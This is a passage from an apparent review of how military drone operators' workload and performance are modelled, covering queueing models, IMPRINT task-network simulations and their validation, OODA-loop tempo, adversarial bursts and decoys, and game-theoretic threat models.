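The balance at 0.5 is stable. If x rises to 0.8, tasks take 29 seconds and the operator is busy only 72.5% of the time, so x falls again. The balance at 0.9 is a tipping point. If x reaches 0.92, tasks take almost 38 seconds and the operator is busy 94% of the time, so x keeps rising until there are no pauses left between tasks. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* (2011), report that whenever there are two balance points, the lower one is stable and the upper one is not.

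At x = 0.92, an operator still finishes each task before the next one arrives, so an observer might not notice the problem at first. A backlog begins to form only at about x = 0.95, when tasks start to take longer than the 40 seconds between arrivals. An operator who never pauses ends up at x = 1, taking 45 seconds per task and finishing 80 tasks an hour while 90 arrive. This can happen at a pace the same operator handled comfortably an hour earlier, for example if a sudden burst of tasks has pushed x past 0.9.

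The fastest sustainable pace is the one with the shortest cycle, S(x)/x. The shortest cycle is about 34 seconds per task, at x near 0.67, and consists of 23 seconds of work and 11 seconds of rest. An operator who rests a third of the time can therefore finish 105 tasks an hour, compared with 80 for one who never rests.

The threshold need not be exact if tasks arrive more slowly than the maximum pace. At one task every 40 seconds, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 keeps the backlog bounded. But a bounded backlog can still be long. At exactly the maximum pace, the rule never shrinks the backlog, so if ten tasks are waiting, ten will keep waiting, and each new task will be delayed by almost six minutes. Savla and Frazzoli left average waiting times for later work. To limit delay, a designer would have to keep arrivals well below the maximum, as in an ordinary queue.

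In their calculations, Savla and Frazzoli used a curve from an earlier experiment, S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds. With a very long memory, the operator can handle at most one task every 34 seconds, at x near 0.66, while an operator who never pauses takes 61 seconds per task. With a very short memory, a moment's rest is enough to restore the operator, and the limit is one task every 21 seconds. The limit therefore depends heavily on τ, which would be hard to measure for a particular person on a particular day.

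### How good is the evidence for the U shape?

Savla and Frazzoli base the U shape on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which they call widely accepted. It holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. In their 1908 paper, Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to choose a white passage over a black one by giving them an electric shock for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with moderate shocks when the passages were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks kept speeding up the learning when the difference was obvious.

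The experiment is only indirect evidence about a drone operator's decision times. It varied the strength of a shock, while x measures how much of the time a person has been working, and the two need not go together. An operator may be half asleep after an hour of sorting routine reports, or terrified while sitting idle and waiting for a missile to arrive.

Savla and Frazzoli had a military setting in mind. In *Human-in-the-loop vehicle routing policies for dynamic environments*, Savla, Temple and Frazzoli consider vehicles that travel to targets and collect information, which a person uses to decide whether each target is friend or foe. The direct evidence for the U-shaped curve is thin. Their 2011 paper describes the experiment behind it as a "loose" justification. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, add evidence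 that they call preliminary. The curve also implies that someone who has been idle for a long time would take 99 seconds over a task that takes 21 at best. Some slowness after a long wait is plausible, but such a large effect suggests that the curve is unreliable at its ends.

Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, reviewed studies of ordinary workplaces and found no predominant way in which service times respond to load. Toll payments near New York took less time in heavy traffic, partly because drivers who had queued for longer had their change ready. In one hospital study, workers sped up as load increased but slowed down after long periods of overwork. Another study found an inverted U, with service times changing by less than 10%. Delasay and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for the separate causes at work in each setting.

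Some studies support one side of the U-shaped curve or the other. On a laboratory production line, people worked more slowly for a while after running out of things to do. Call-centre agents slowed down during long periods without a break. So it is reasonable to expect some drone operators to slow down after too much work or too little, but a designer would have to measure the curve for the actual task.

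The review also separates the load at a given moment from the load over the preceding period. Savla and Frazzoli's model operator responds only to the load over the preceding period, and works no faster when 20 tasks are waiting than when one is. Real people do respond to a queue they can see. In the experiments reported in *Humans Are Not Machines*, people worked more slowly when they could not see the queue's length well. A system that holds tasks back to protect the operator might therefore slow the operator down if it also hides those tasks.

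### Errors, priorities and tasks that expire

The basic model counts correctly and incorrectly finished tasks equally. But an operator may speed up under load by checking less. Siew therefore proposed maximising *useful throughput*, the number of tasks done correctly per unit of time, and tested the idea with multiple-choice verbal analogies. The results supported controlling people's workload. Siew analysed people whose speed changed with workload separately from people whose error rate did, which suggests that one curve will not fit everyone.

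Errors may barely change the best pace. If the operator in the invented example made errors at the rate Lee and colleagues found, the best x would move only from 0.67 to about 0.65, because the error rate rises gradually. But about a third of decisions would be wrong, so the operator would make one correct decision every 51 seconds. If errors rose sharply with busyness, the operator would need much more rest.

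Later models let the operator choose how carefully to work. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) describes software that recommends treating a task carefully, treating it normally, skipping it or resting. Careful work earns a higher reward but takes longer and tires the operator more, and every waiting task incurs a penalty. In the paper's main example, an operator in a good state should work carefully when the queue is short and switch to normal treatment as it grows. A tired operator should rest when the queue is long and skip tasks when it is very long.

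For some settings, the best policy was to skip tasks at a moderate queue length but handle them again at a longer one. Operators would have good reason to distrust such advice, and Gupta and Srivastava derive conditions under which it does not arise. They tested the policy only in calculations, which assume that the software knows the operator's mental state exactly. They suggest measuring that state with EEG or eye tracking, but neither can yet come close to that accuracy in a moving vehicle.

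Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, schedule rest directly. Their operator has a fixed number of tasks, a fixed total time and a cap on busyness. The best plan is to work without stopping until reaching the cap, and then to alternate rest and work, reaching the cap again at the end of each task. This follows largely from their assumption that busyness below the cap has no effect on performance, which leaves no reason to rest earlier. Their model also has no new tasks arriving, so the plan suits an analyst with a folder of images better than an operator in a fight.

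Savla and Frazzoli proved that an operator can get through more work if the tasks vary in size than if they are all equal, and suggested repackaging work to make task sizes as uneven as possible. This advice needs testing before use, because in their model the operator's speed on a task depends only on x at the start. In their extreme example, a few tasks would each take over an hour, all at the initial speed. A real person would slow down partway through, and much of the advantage would probably disappear.

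Tasks also differ in importance. Savla and Frazzoli's operator takes them in order of arrival, so a request to stop a mistaken attack would wait behind routine fuel reports. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) keeps the order of arrival but gives each task a weight and a deadline. The operator examines evidence from regions a drone has visited, and accuracy improves with the time spent on each. Software suggests how long to spend, balancing the gain in accuracy against the value the waiting tasks lose. The deadlines are soft, meaning that a late task loses value at a steady rate. That may suit routine surveillance, but a warning about an incoming missile is worthless after impact.

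When tasks expire, they leave the queue on their own and keep the backlog bounded, so the goal becomes finishing as many tasks as possible in time. Over a short period, the threshold rule can do worse at this than working without a pause. Suppose the operator in the invented example has a τ of ten minutes, x at 0.95 and plenty of tasks waiting. A threshold of 0.67 would require a rest of about three and a half minutes, during which five more tasks would arrive. The operator would then finish about 11 tasks in the first ten minutes, compared with 14 without a rest, and would catch up after about 18 minutes. A threshold of 0.85 would require only a one-minute rest and would also allow about 14 tasks in the first ten minutes. The best threshold therefore depends on how long the demand will last, which an operator under attack usually does not know.

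## Simulating the operator task by task

In the queueing models, the operator does one task at a time. But a fighter pilot may steer, watch a drone and listen to the radio at once, and the difficulty depends on which tasks overlap. A *task-network simulation* represents these overlaps. The US Army's tool for building one is IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, which Fortune and colleagues used in their speech study. Analysts can use IMPRINT to look for overload while a vehicle is still being designed and changes are cheap.

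IMPRINT is a discrete-event simulation, so its clock jumps from one event to the next, such as a message arriving or a task ending.

### Building a task network

An analyst first lists the operator's tasks in order, usually with help from people who know the job. If the mission can branch, the analyst assigns a probability to each branch. The analyst also gives each task a duration, which can vary randomly between runs, and a demand score for each channel it uses (visual, auditory, cognitive, speech or movement).

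Standard descriptions help the analyst choose the scores. On the cognitive scale described in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), an automatic response scores 1.0, a judgement about one aspect of a situation 4.6, a judgement about several aspects 6.8, and a calculation 7.0.

The software adds up the scores of all the tasks in progress. It can also add a penalty when tasks compete for the same mental resources, following multiple resource theory. *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) states that IMPRINT reports a new total each time a task begins or ends. The analyst runs the model many times, because tasks overlap differently in each run, and then looks for peaks in the total and the tasks that caused them.

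Suppose a pilot is checking a drone's status on a display when a radio message comes in. The demand scores below come from *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

| Task | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drone's status | 4.4 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Receive a radio message | 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

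The other numbers in this example are invented. The status check takes six seconds. The message arrives after four seconds and takes five. Both tasks require thought, so while they overlap the model adds a penalty of half their combined cognitive score, which is 4.6. The workload is then:

- 9.0 for the first four seconds;
- 9.0 + 9.6 + 4.6 = 23.2 for the next two seconds;
- 9.6 for the last three seconds.

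The average over the nine seconds is about 12.4, little more than half the peak. If the message had arrived two seconds later, the workload would never have exceeded 9.6. Suppose the status check can take anywhere from three to nine seconds, with every duration equally likely. It overlaps with the message only if it lasts more than four seconds, which happens in five runs out of six. An analyst who ran the model only once could miss the peak.

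The totals can be no more accurate than the scores they combine. Adding 4.4 points for looking to 4.6 points for thinking assumes that a point means the same on both scales, much as adding the six NASA-TLX ratings does. Analysts often treat a total above 60 as overload, but that threshold comes from earlier models, and there is no obvious reason it should suit every job.

### A pilot with three drones

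In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) modelled a fighter pilot who commands three drones against four enemy aircraft. They built the model from an earlier simulator study, in which nine experienced former military pilots each flew four trials. The pilots had ten minutes to destroy the enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber arrived. A trial ended early if all the enemies, all the drones or the pilot were shot down.

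The model runs four groups of tasks in parallel: flying the aircraft, using the drones, fighting with the pilot's own aircraft, and listening to the radio. People who had helped develop the simulator supplied the demand scores. The task times and probabilities came from videos of the nine pilots. For example, the pilots repeated 12% of their commands. About 47% of the commands were high-level orders to attack, and 35% were simple steering instructions.

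The researchers ran the model 1,000 times with the drones and 1,000 times without. On average, 1.58 of the four enemies survived with the drones and 3.78 without. The average workload, taken from 30 runs, was 42.3 with the drones and 33.8 without. In the run they describe in detail, workload passed 60 twice, both times when a radio message came in. It peaked at 61, when the pilot was also scanning the surroundings, navigating and checking whether a target had been destroyed. The researchers concluded that the workload was generally manageable, but that pilots might have to delay or hand over some of their communications.

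The peak of 61 is so close to the threshold that small errors matter, and several errors probably made it too low. The total scores in the published paper leave out the auditory scores listed in the thesis, so a radio message counts as 6.6 instead of 9.6. If the simulation used the lower totals, it understated the workload of the tasks that caused the peaks. The model also left out the physical strain of hard manoeuvres and assumed all pilots were equally able.

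Andrews checked the model against the results of the same nine pilots, aiming for an error within 10%. The average error was 1.04% for the number of surviving drones and 5.71% for the number of surviving enemies. These are good matches, but the model's inputs included the pilots' own results, such as the 55% chance that an enemy would be destroyed in an encounter with a drone. The check therefore shows mainly that the analyst built the network correctly, not that the model would work for other pilots.

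The model matched mission time less well. Simulated missions averaged 9.42 minutes, compared with 8.58 minutes for the real trials. Andrews found no statistical difference because the two 99% confidence intervals overlapped. But wide intervals overlap more easily, and a 95% interval calculated the same way would run from about 7.9 to 9.2 minutes for the real trials, which excludes the model's average. Andrews suspected that the simulated missions took longer because the model could not handle several attacks in quick succession. That is a serious weakness, since a pilot is most likely to be overloaded when attacks come close together.

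The check covered survival and mission time but not workload, so the figures of 42.3 and 61 remain untested.

The thesis also used the model to compare ways of commanding the drones. When simulated pilots gave only high-level orders, about one fewer enemy survived per run than when they gave only steering instructions. The difference was statistically significant, but with 1,000 runs for each method even a small difference would be. Extra runs reduce the effect of randomness on the results, but they add no evidence about real pilots, which came from nine people.

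### Predicted overload that nobody felt

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, the study of delivery-drone pilots, allows a harder test because it both predicted and measured workload. Six pilots from the company Wing each supervised simulated drones in two one-hour sessions, first with about 30 drones in the air and then with about 76. The drones flew themselves, so the pilots mostly watched the airspace and the weather. In each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two did, and finally the weather turned bad.

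IMPRINT normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this unrealistic for drones that need so little individual attention, and used a formula in which each extra drone adds less than the one before:

w = a(1 + r ln n).

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how quickly workload grows with n. The researchers set r to 0.5, based on earlier projects. Monitoring 30 drones is then about 2.7 times as demanding as monitoring one, and monitoring 76 is about 3.2 times as demanding. Even with workload growing this slowly, the predictions were far above the measurements. The sensor estimates in the table are based on heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech, muscle activity and noise.

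| Average number of drones in the air | Predicted workload | Estimate from sensors | Pilots' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 78 | 29 | 24 |
| 31 | 78 | 29 | 21 |
| 76 | 92 | 29 | 18 |

The model predicted workload above the threshold of 60 for the average pilot, even in routine periods with about 30 drones. The extra drones raised the prediction by 14 points, but the sensor estimates did not change and the pilots' ratings fell. Practice may explain the lower ratings, since the session with more drones always came second.

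The model made its largest error on the two crewed aircraft. It treated them as independent problems and added their demands, which raised the predicted workload to 102 with about 30 drones and 119 with about 76. The sensor estimates for the same periods were between 26 and 28, about the same as in routine ones. In the sessions with fewer drones, the two aircraft were close enough together on the display for pilots to follow both at once. A model that only adds task demands will overestimate workload in such cases unless the analyst anticipates the overlap.

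The researchers' spoken questions do not explain the gap, since hearing and speech together contributed only about 5 of the 78 points.

The measurements have problems too. Pilots rated seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 100. A pilot who gave the highest rating to seeing and thinking and the lowest to everything else would score only 39, so the score could easily hide an overload in those two. The sensor estimates could not go above 100, while the predictions did, so a value of 60 probably does not represent the same workload on both scales. But the pilots had good situational awareness throughout, which makes constant overload hard to believe.

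The study therefore shows that the model gave false alarms. It can't show whether the model would detect real overload, because none of the pilots appears to have been overloaded. The researchers also go too far when they say that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm performance, because the results show only that six pilots coped with drones that rarely needed them.

### The cost of handing over a task

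Rowan compared IMPRINT's predictions with measurements in three experiments, each with 40 people, most of them military officers. The participants did the same NASA multitasking test as people in the speech study.

In the first experiment, participants did everything by hand at two levels of difficulty. The harder level had 12 radio calls instead of 3, and 10 fuel-pump failures instead of 1. The predicted average workload rose only from 38.5 to 41.1, but the predicted workload had many more peaks. At the harder level, participants scored lower on the test and rated their workload higher when asked every minute. Their pupils also widened slightly in the five seconds after a radio call, which fits the predicted peaks.

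The model predicted workload less well during calls meant for other aircraft. It predicted a dip, but the participants' pupils widened about as much as they did for calls to their own aircraft. A person has to listen to a call to find out whom it is for, which the model may not have accounted for.

The second experiment automated the tracking task for part of the session. Six of the first seven participants did not notice and kept moving the joystick, although several signs on the display showed that the automation was on and a different sound had marked the start. Rowan told later participants to expect both modes. A task network contains the tasks the analyst expects the operator to do, so it can predict a drop in workload when the real operator is still doing the old task.

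In the third experiment, conditions switched every five minutes during a 20-minute session. Rowan compared the width of participants' pupils before and after each switch, using periods of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds on either side. Pupils were wider after the switch for periods of up to 30 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant at 60 seconds. Rowan concluded that workload can stay raised for up to 30 seconds after control passes between person and machine.

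The increase is plausible, but its duration is uncertain. A ten-second burst of effort could raise the average for the whole 30 seconds, and the results for 60 seconds (p = 0.10 for the left eye and 0.08 for the right) do not show that the effect had ended. Test scores did not change significantly around the switches, so the extra effort had no visible effect on performance.

Rowan then added a "transition" task to the model, with a demand score of 7.6 for 30 seconds after each switch. This raised the predicted average for the whole session by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Although this increase is small, the extra demand could matter a great deal if a system hands over tasks when the operator is already close to overload. Rowan chose the new task after seeing the data, so the revised model still needs a test with new participants.

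### Memory, trust and learning

IMPRINT does not represent how a person thinks, so if a pilot might forget a radio frequency, the analyst has to include that possibility and estimate how often it happens. A *cognitive architecture* is designed to produce such errors from a general theory of the mind. The software crew member in the synthetic teammate project is based on one called ACT-R. In ACT-R, a memory strengthens with each use and fades with time, and the simulated person fails to recall it when it is too weak. A simulated pilot who hears a frequency and then deals with an attack for a minute may therefore forget it, even though the analyst never specified that error.

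This makes cognitive architectures better suited to explaining why a particular error happens. They also take more work to apply, because the modeller must describe the knowledge and steps behind each task. According to Rowan, they do not usually predict workload. Rowan discusses a proposal by Lebiere and colleagues to connect the two kinds of model. IMPRINT would track the mission and its tasks, while ACT-R would simulate how the operator carries them out.

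Both kinds of model are mostly useful over seconds and minutes. Trust and learning change over whole missions, and *system dynamics* is a method for modelling these slower changes. Wang and Kosowski (2019) reviewed system dynamics and discrete-event simulation for the Australian defence department in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*. They point out that combat simulations often model the machines in detail but represent their operators poorly.

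A system-dynamics model represents quantities that affect one another in feedback loops. Suppose the drones make a visible mistake, and the operator trusts them less and intervenes more often. The effect depends on how busy the operator is. If the operator has time to spare, the interventions improve the drones' performance, and trust recovers. If the operator is already busy, the extra work leads to mistakes and delays, so performance and trust fall further, prompting still more interventions.

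Wang and Kosowski also distinguish short-term learning, in which operators get faster at using the controls and reading the displays, from long-term learning, in which they change their expectations of how well the system will perform. An IMPRINT model with fixed task times includes neither. But a system-dynamics model needs numbers for how quickly trust falls and recovers, and these are hard to measure. It also follows gradual trends, so it is poorly suited to finding the two seconds when a radio message coincides with an attack.

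### Language models as simulated operators

A newer idea is to use a language model to simulate the operator. DARPA's Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) programme aims to use generative AI to create simulated human teammates and study how they work with AI systems. These teammates would be similar to *digital twins*, which are computer models of particular people or machines, usually based on data from the originals.

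A language model could make a plausible decision in a situation that no analyst had foreseen, which a task network cannot do. But unlike a human operator, it does not have to look away from one display to read another, and it can read 50 messages without getting tired. Its designers would have to impose human limits on what it sees, how much it remembers and how long it takes. They could take the timings from a task network, but any errors in those timings would carry over to the twin.

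A simulated pilot's convincing explanation for missing an alert doesn't show that a real pilot would miss it. To test a simulated operator, researchers could give it and real operators the same unfamiliar scenario, then compare which alerts each missed and how late they responded. Simulated operators should also vary as much as real ones do, since a force needs to know how its weaker operators will cope, not just its average ones.

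### What would count as validation

Rowan explains that the US Defense Department defines *validation* as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. *Verification* only checks that the software matches its designers' description. *Accreditation* is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a particular purpose. The Army has accredited IMPRINT, but that does not validate every model built with it.

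How accurate a model has to be depends on its intended use. A designer choosing between two cockpit displays only needs to know which one causes less workload. Rowan's models ranked conditions reasonably well, correctly predicting more workload at the harder level and less when the tracking was automated. A commander deciding whether a pilot can take on another drone needs to know how close the pilot is to failing. The predictions in the delivery study were about three times the sensor estimates, so they would have been a poor basis for that decision.

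Even a model that predicts average workload correctly could fail to predict which pilot would respond too late to a missile. Suppose one pilot has a workload of 42 for a whole ten-minute mission, and another has a workload of 40 for nine minutes and 60 for the one minute in which a missile is approaching. Both average 42, but only the second pilot reaches the overload line.

A model also has to predict what happens after workload passes the overload threshold. The pilot might work faster, skip the radio call, make a mistake or cope for a few seconds. The model of the pilot with three drones drew task times and success rates from fixed distributions based on the videos, so it could report an overload but could not show how that overload would change the fight.

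Mitchell and colleagues designed a more suitable test for the Army to find out whether performance fell during the combinations of tasks for which an existing IMPRINT model had predicted high workload. Six soldiers crewed two simulated combat vehicles and did tasks similar to those in the model. The experimenters paused the missions several times, and the soldiers rated their workload from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that less important tasks were suffering and 5 meant that they were falling behind and losing track of the full picture. The soldiers also answered factual questions, such as how many buildings their ground robot had entered, and the researchers compared the answers with what had happened.

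A full test would need more people, including some whose data the modellers had never used. The modellers would have to set the demand scores and the overload threshold before seeing any results. Some conditions would have to be hard enough to make people fail, and the experimenters would record each missed call, late order and wrong decision, and when it happened.

They would also have to score the predictions on more than overall accuracy, because failures are rare. Suppose operators fail in 5 of 100 one-minute periods. A model that never predicts a failure is right 95 times and is useless. Another model predicts failure in 15 periods and catches 4 of the 5 real failures. With 11 false alarms and one miss, it is right only 88 times, but it would be far more useful to a designer looking for dangerous moments. The researchers should also compare the detailed model with a simple rule, such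 as predicting failure whenever three radio calls arrive within a minute. If the rule catches as many failures with no more false alarms, the detailed model is not worth the effort for predicting failures.

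## What changes when an opponent sets the tempo

In most of the models and experiments so far, events arrived on a schedule that did not depend on how the operator was coping. An opponent in combat can watch for slow or confused responses and create the next problem when the operator is least able to handle it.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known military account of tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose briefings appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Boyd described a fight as a contest between people who each repeat four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). For example, a fighter pilot sees an enemy jet turn, works out that the enemy pilot is trying to get behind, chooses a counter-turn and makes it. If the enemy turns again before the pilot has finished, the counter-turn is based on a situation that has already passed.

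Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces the slide on which Boyd recommends operating at a faster tempo than adversaries or, better still, getting inside their loop. Adversaries then become confused because they cannot form a mental picture that matches what is happening. In *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Boyd pointed out that orientation shapes observation, decision and action. A radar crew that already expects a missile, for example, is more likely to take an ambiguous blip for one.

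NATO defines tempo as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy", according to the Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023). Each side has to respond to the other's actions, so a force that acts faster gives enemy operators more decisions to make and less time for each.

The main objection to the loop is that acting faster does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The Canadian article points out that if the information or the orientation is wrong, faster processing may only hasten a bad decision. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, adds that a side can complete its own loop so quickly that it loses track of what the enemy is doing. That side may do better to wait until acting gives it the greatest advantage.

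This is a fair objection to the slogan "decide faster", but less so to Boyd. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* notes that Boyd understood the value of relative tempo and did not simply recommend speed. *Time, Tempo, and Command*, however, holds that success depends largely on deciding faster than the opponent, and that many armies wrongly treat time as something a commander can control. The two views are easier to reconcile if each decision has a deadline, because the operator then has to decide before it but can usefully spend any remaining time on checking.

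However, telling an overloaded operator to slow down and think may not help. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich report that planning was associated with better performance when tasks were complex and people felt they had plenty of mental resources. Performance declined when people chose to plan despite feeling short of mental resources.

JAPCC also doubts that the loop applies much beyond one-on-one air combat. An operator supervising eight drones takes part in at least eight loops running at different speeds, and must divide their attention among them. An opponent can therefore slow the operator's response to one drone by causing problems for another.

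### What an opponent can do to the operator's inputs

An opponent can bunch events without increasing their number. Suppose ten requests arrive at once every ten minutes and each takes 30 seconds to handle. The operator is busy half the time. At that utilisation, the simplest queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently, gives an average wait of 30 seconds. With bunching, the average wait is 135 seconds and the last request waits four and a half minutes, delays that a planner who looked only at utilisation would miss.

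False events, such as decoys, violate the assumption that all arriving work is worth doing. Suppose real contacts take 30 seconds each and keep an operator busy 20% of the time, and the enemy adds three decoys for every real contact. If each decoy also takes 30 seconds to examine, utilisation rises to 80%, and the average wait in the same formula rises from 7.5 seconds to two minutes.

Decoys also make people doubt what they see. Price (2023), writing about Boyd's ideas, argues that doubt slows orientation and reduces the speed and quality of decisions. If doubt adds six seconds to each check, utilisation in the example rises to 96% and the average wait rises to more than 14 minutes. Most queueing models treat service time as a property of the task or the operator, but here the enemy has lengthened it.

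When an opponent jams or cuts communications, the operator can no longer be assumed to learn of a task when it arises or to get an answer through. Delayed requests may arrive all at once when the link returns. A ten-minute break in a link that normally carries a request every 40 seconds leaves 15 requests waiting, some about situations that no longer exist. An operator who can't tell which are out of date has to check them all.

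An opponent can also make several vehicles need help at the same moment, for example by jamming satellite navigation across an area. The fan-out formula, which assumes problems are evenly spaced, gave a limit of 11 drones when each needed a minute of attention after ten minutes alone. If all 11 lose their way at once, the last one waits ten minutes for help. The formula would still give a limit of about 11, because the average neglect time and interaction time need not change much.

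### A burst of tasks

We can use the invented operator from the queueing models, with illustrative numbers, to work out how a burst affects a person who slows under load. The operator's service time is S(x) = 20 + 100(x − 0.5)² seconds, where x is recent busyness, and tasks arrive every 40 seconds. The memory constant τ is 600 seconds, and the operator starts at the stable balance of x = 0.5.

A burst of extra tasks now arrives together with a regular one, and the operator works without pause. After t seconds of continuous work,

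x = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/600).

The curve gives the duration of each task from the value of x when the task starts. Adding up the tasks one at a time gives the table below. The last column is the number of tasks finished minus the number of regular tasks that have arrived since the burst.

| Tasks finished | Time since the burst | x | Time for the next task | Reduction in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 minutes | 0.65 | 22 seconds | 5 |
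| 20 | 7.5 minutes | 0.76 | 27 seconds | 9 |
| 30 | 12.4 minutes | 0.85 | 33 seconds | 12 |
| 34 | 14.6 minutes | 0.88 | 35 seconds | 13 |
| 40 | 18.2 minutes | 0.92 | 38 seconds | 13 |
| 47 | 22.7 minutes | 0.95 | 40 seconds | 13 |

The reduction never exceeds 13. A burst of 12 extra tasks, plus the regular one, creates an initial backlog of 13, so the operator clears it in just under 15 minutes. By then x is 0.88, slightly below the tipping point of about 0.9. Short pauses between tasks then lower x, but it takes about another 15 minutes to reach 0.8.

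With 13 extra tasks, the operator gets within one task of catching up but never catches up. After about 23 minutes, each task takes longer than the 40 seconds between arrivals, and the backlog starts to grow, eventually by ten tasks an hour. With 20 extra tasks, the backlog falls from 21 to 8 before it grows. Someone watching the screen after 20 minutes would see the queue shrinking and wrongly conclude that the operator would catch up.

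How large a burst an operator can absorb depends on what happened before it. An operator who starts at x = 0.7 can absorb only five extra tasks. With six, the operator would briefly clear the backlog but end with x at 0.92, above the tipping point, and the regular tasks alone would then build a new backlog. An opponent who first sends a steady trickle of minor problems could therefore overload the operator with a much smaller burst.

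The figure of 12 comes from invented numbers and should not be applied to a real operator. Whether any limit exists also depends on how much overwork slows the operator. If this operator never took more than 40 seconds per task, every burst would eventually clear. The workplace studies that Delasay and colleagues reviewed found no standard pattern of slowing, so some real operators may have no such limit.

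### Holding tasks back when they expire

If tasks can wait, holding some back prevents the collapse. An operator who receives a new task only when x is at or below 0.67 can clear the burst of 20 in about an hour, but one who never paused would never clear it.

In combat, many tasks cannot wait an hour. Suppose each task expires after eight minutes. An operator who works without pause finishes all 21 initial tasks with about five seconds to spare. Under the 0.67 rule, the operator finishes 19, and the other two expire while the software is limiting the operator's workload. If the tasks expired after 90 seconds, the operator would finish only four under either rule, so choosing the right four would matter far more than the timing of rest.

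Working without pause still has a drawback. After eight minutes, about a dozen regular tasks are waiting under either rule, but x is about 0.77 for the operator who never paused and 0.68 for the one who did. Whether pausing was worth the loss of two tasks depends on whether a second burst follows. The opponent decides whether to send one, and an opponent who understands the release rule can use it to time the burst.

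### Models that include a threat

In *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants*, Iversen and DiVita (2019) set out to predict how a US warship's performance changes with threat lethality. They vary lethality by changing the number, variety and behaviour of incoming aircraft and missiles.

Much of the study concerns the tactical action officer, who is in charge of fighting the ship. This officer has to follow the Aegis combat system on one terminal, internal calls on a handset, messages in a chat program, other data on web pages, and the rest of the battle group by radio. None of these sources is integrated with the others.

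The model consists of a scenario, the ship's systems and its operators. Software generates the flight paths of the threats, which trigger events on the simulated systems. Each simulated operator responds through an OODA loop of tasks and talks to the rest of the team through a communications loop. The model records how long each task takes, which can show where work builds up and where automation might help most.

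This is a better question than how busy one officer is, because it connects delays to whether the ship survives. The published curve shows performance dropping steeply as threats get more lethal, but it is a sketch of what Iversen and DiVita expected, and they had not yet validated the model. They explain that fleet exercises usually involve one or two threats at a time, while an enemy might send five or six. The exercises also yield only one or two data points a year, and the curve needs tens or hundreds.

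The simulated missiles also follow paths generated in advance, so the attack would not adapt if the Navy removed the bottleneck at one officer's station. A real enemy would then have reason to look for another bottleneck.

Dobson and Carley, in *Did the Cyber Team Win?*, simulate a nine-person military team defending 500 computers against adversaries of six levels of sophistication. A team of average skill copes with the lower four levels. Against the top two, it spends much of its time reacting, finding and restoring computers the enemy has already taken over. Replacing four average members with experts cuts average compromise time by 93.8%.

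That drop follows largely from the inputs. The formula for how readily a defender restores a computer multiplies skill and experience by a Fibonacci number. Dobson and Carley added this multiplier because the formula made too little difference without it. With it, an expert is almost ten times as likely to succeed as an average member with the same experience. The simulation shows how a defending team can end up constantly reacting, but it is weak evidence of how much an expert helps.

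Game theory, the mathematics of decisions by people or machines whose choices affect one another, deals with the enemy's choices directly. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article for the Australian Army, argues that most AI is unsuited to war because its decision methods assume that only one agent is acting. Such a system treats everything it did not cause as chance, so it may attribute an enemy vehicle's movement to randomness and miss a change in the enemy's plan.

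A small invented game illustrates the harm this can do. An operator can closely watch only one of two approach routes, and the table gives the chance that an attack gets through.

| | Attack from the north | Attack from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the north | 20% | 50% |
| Operator watches the south | 80% | 20% |

Suppose past attacks came equally from the north and the south. Software that assumes the enemy won't react to the operator's choices will advise always watching the north, because 35% of attacks would then get through on average, compared with 50% for always watching the south. An enemy who notices will attack only from the south, and half the attacks will succeed. If the operator instead watches the north two-thirds of the time, at random, 40% will get through whichever side the enemy attacks from. This is the operator's part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of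 choices in which neither opponent can do better by changing only its own choice.

Game theory has been applied to military problems of this kind before. Rufus Isaacs used it in the 1950s to work out how a missile should chase an aircraft that is trying to evade it, and the US Navy later based doctrine on a game between a surface ship and a submarine. Both sides' speeds and turning rates are known in these games, but a human enemy's goals and beliefs are much harder to express in equations.

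The Australian article proposes a framework in which every person and machine, friend or enemy, runs an OODA loop. Each estimates the others' state, including their goals, weaknesses and morale. It also estimates what the others believe, and what they think others believe, since deception works on beliefs. It then solves a game based on those estimates and acts on the solution. This chain of beliefs about beliefs has no end in principle, but the article cites studies suggesting that the deeper layers matter less and less. An unsure agent's best move may be to gather information, for instance by moving to a better viewpoint or asking a teammate.

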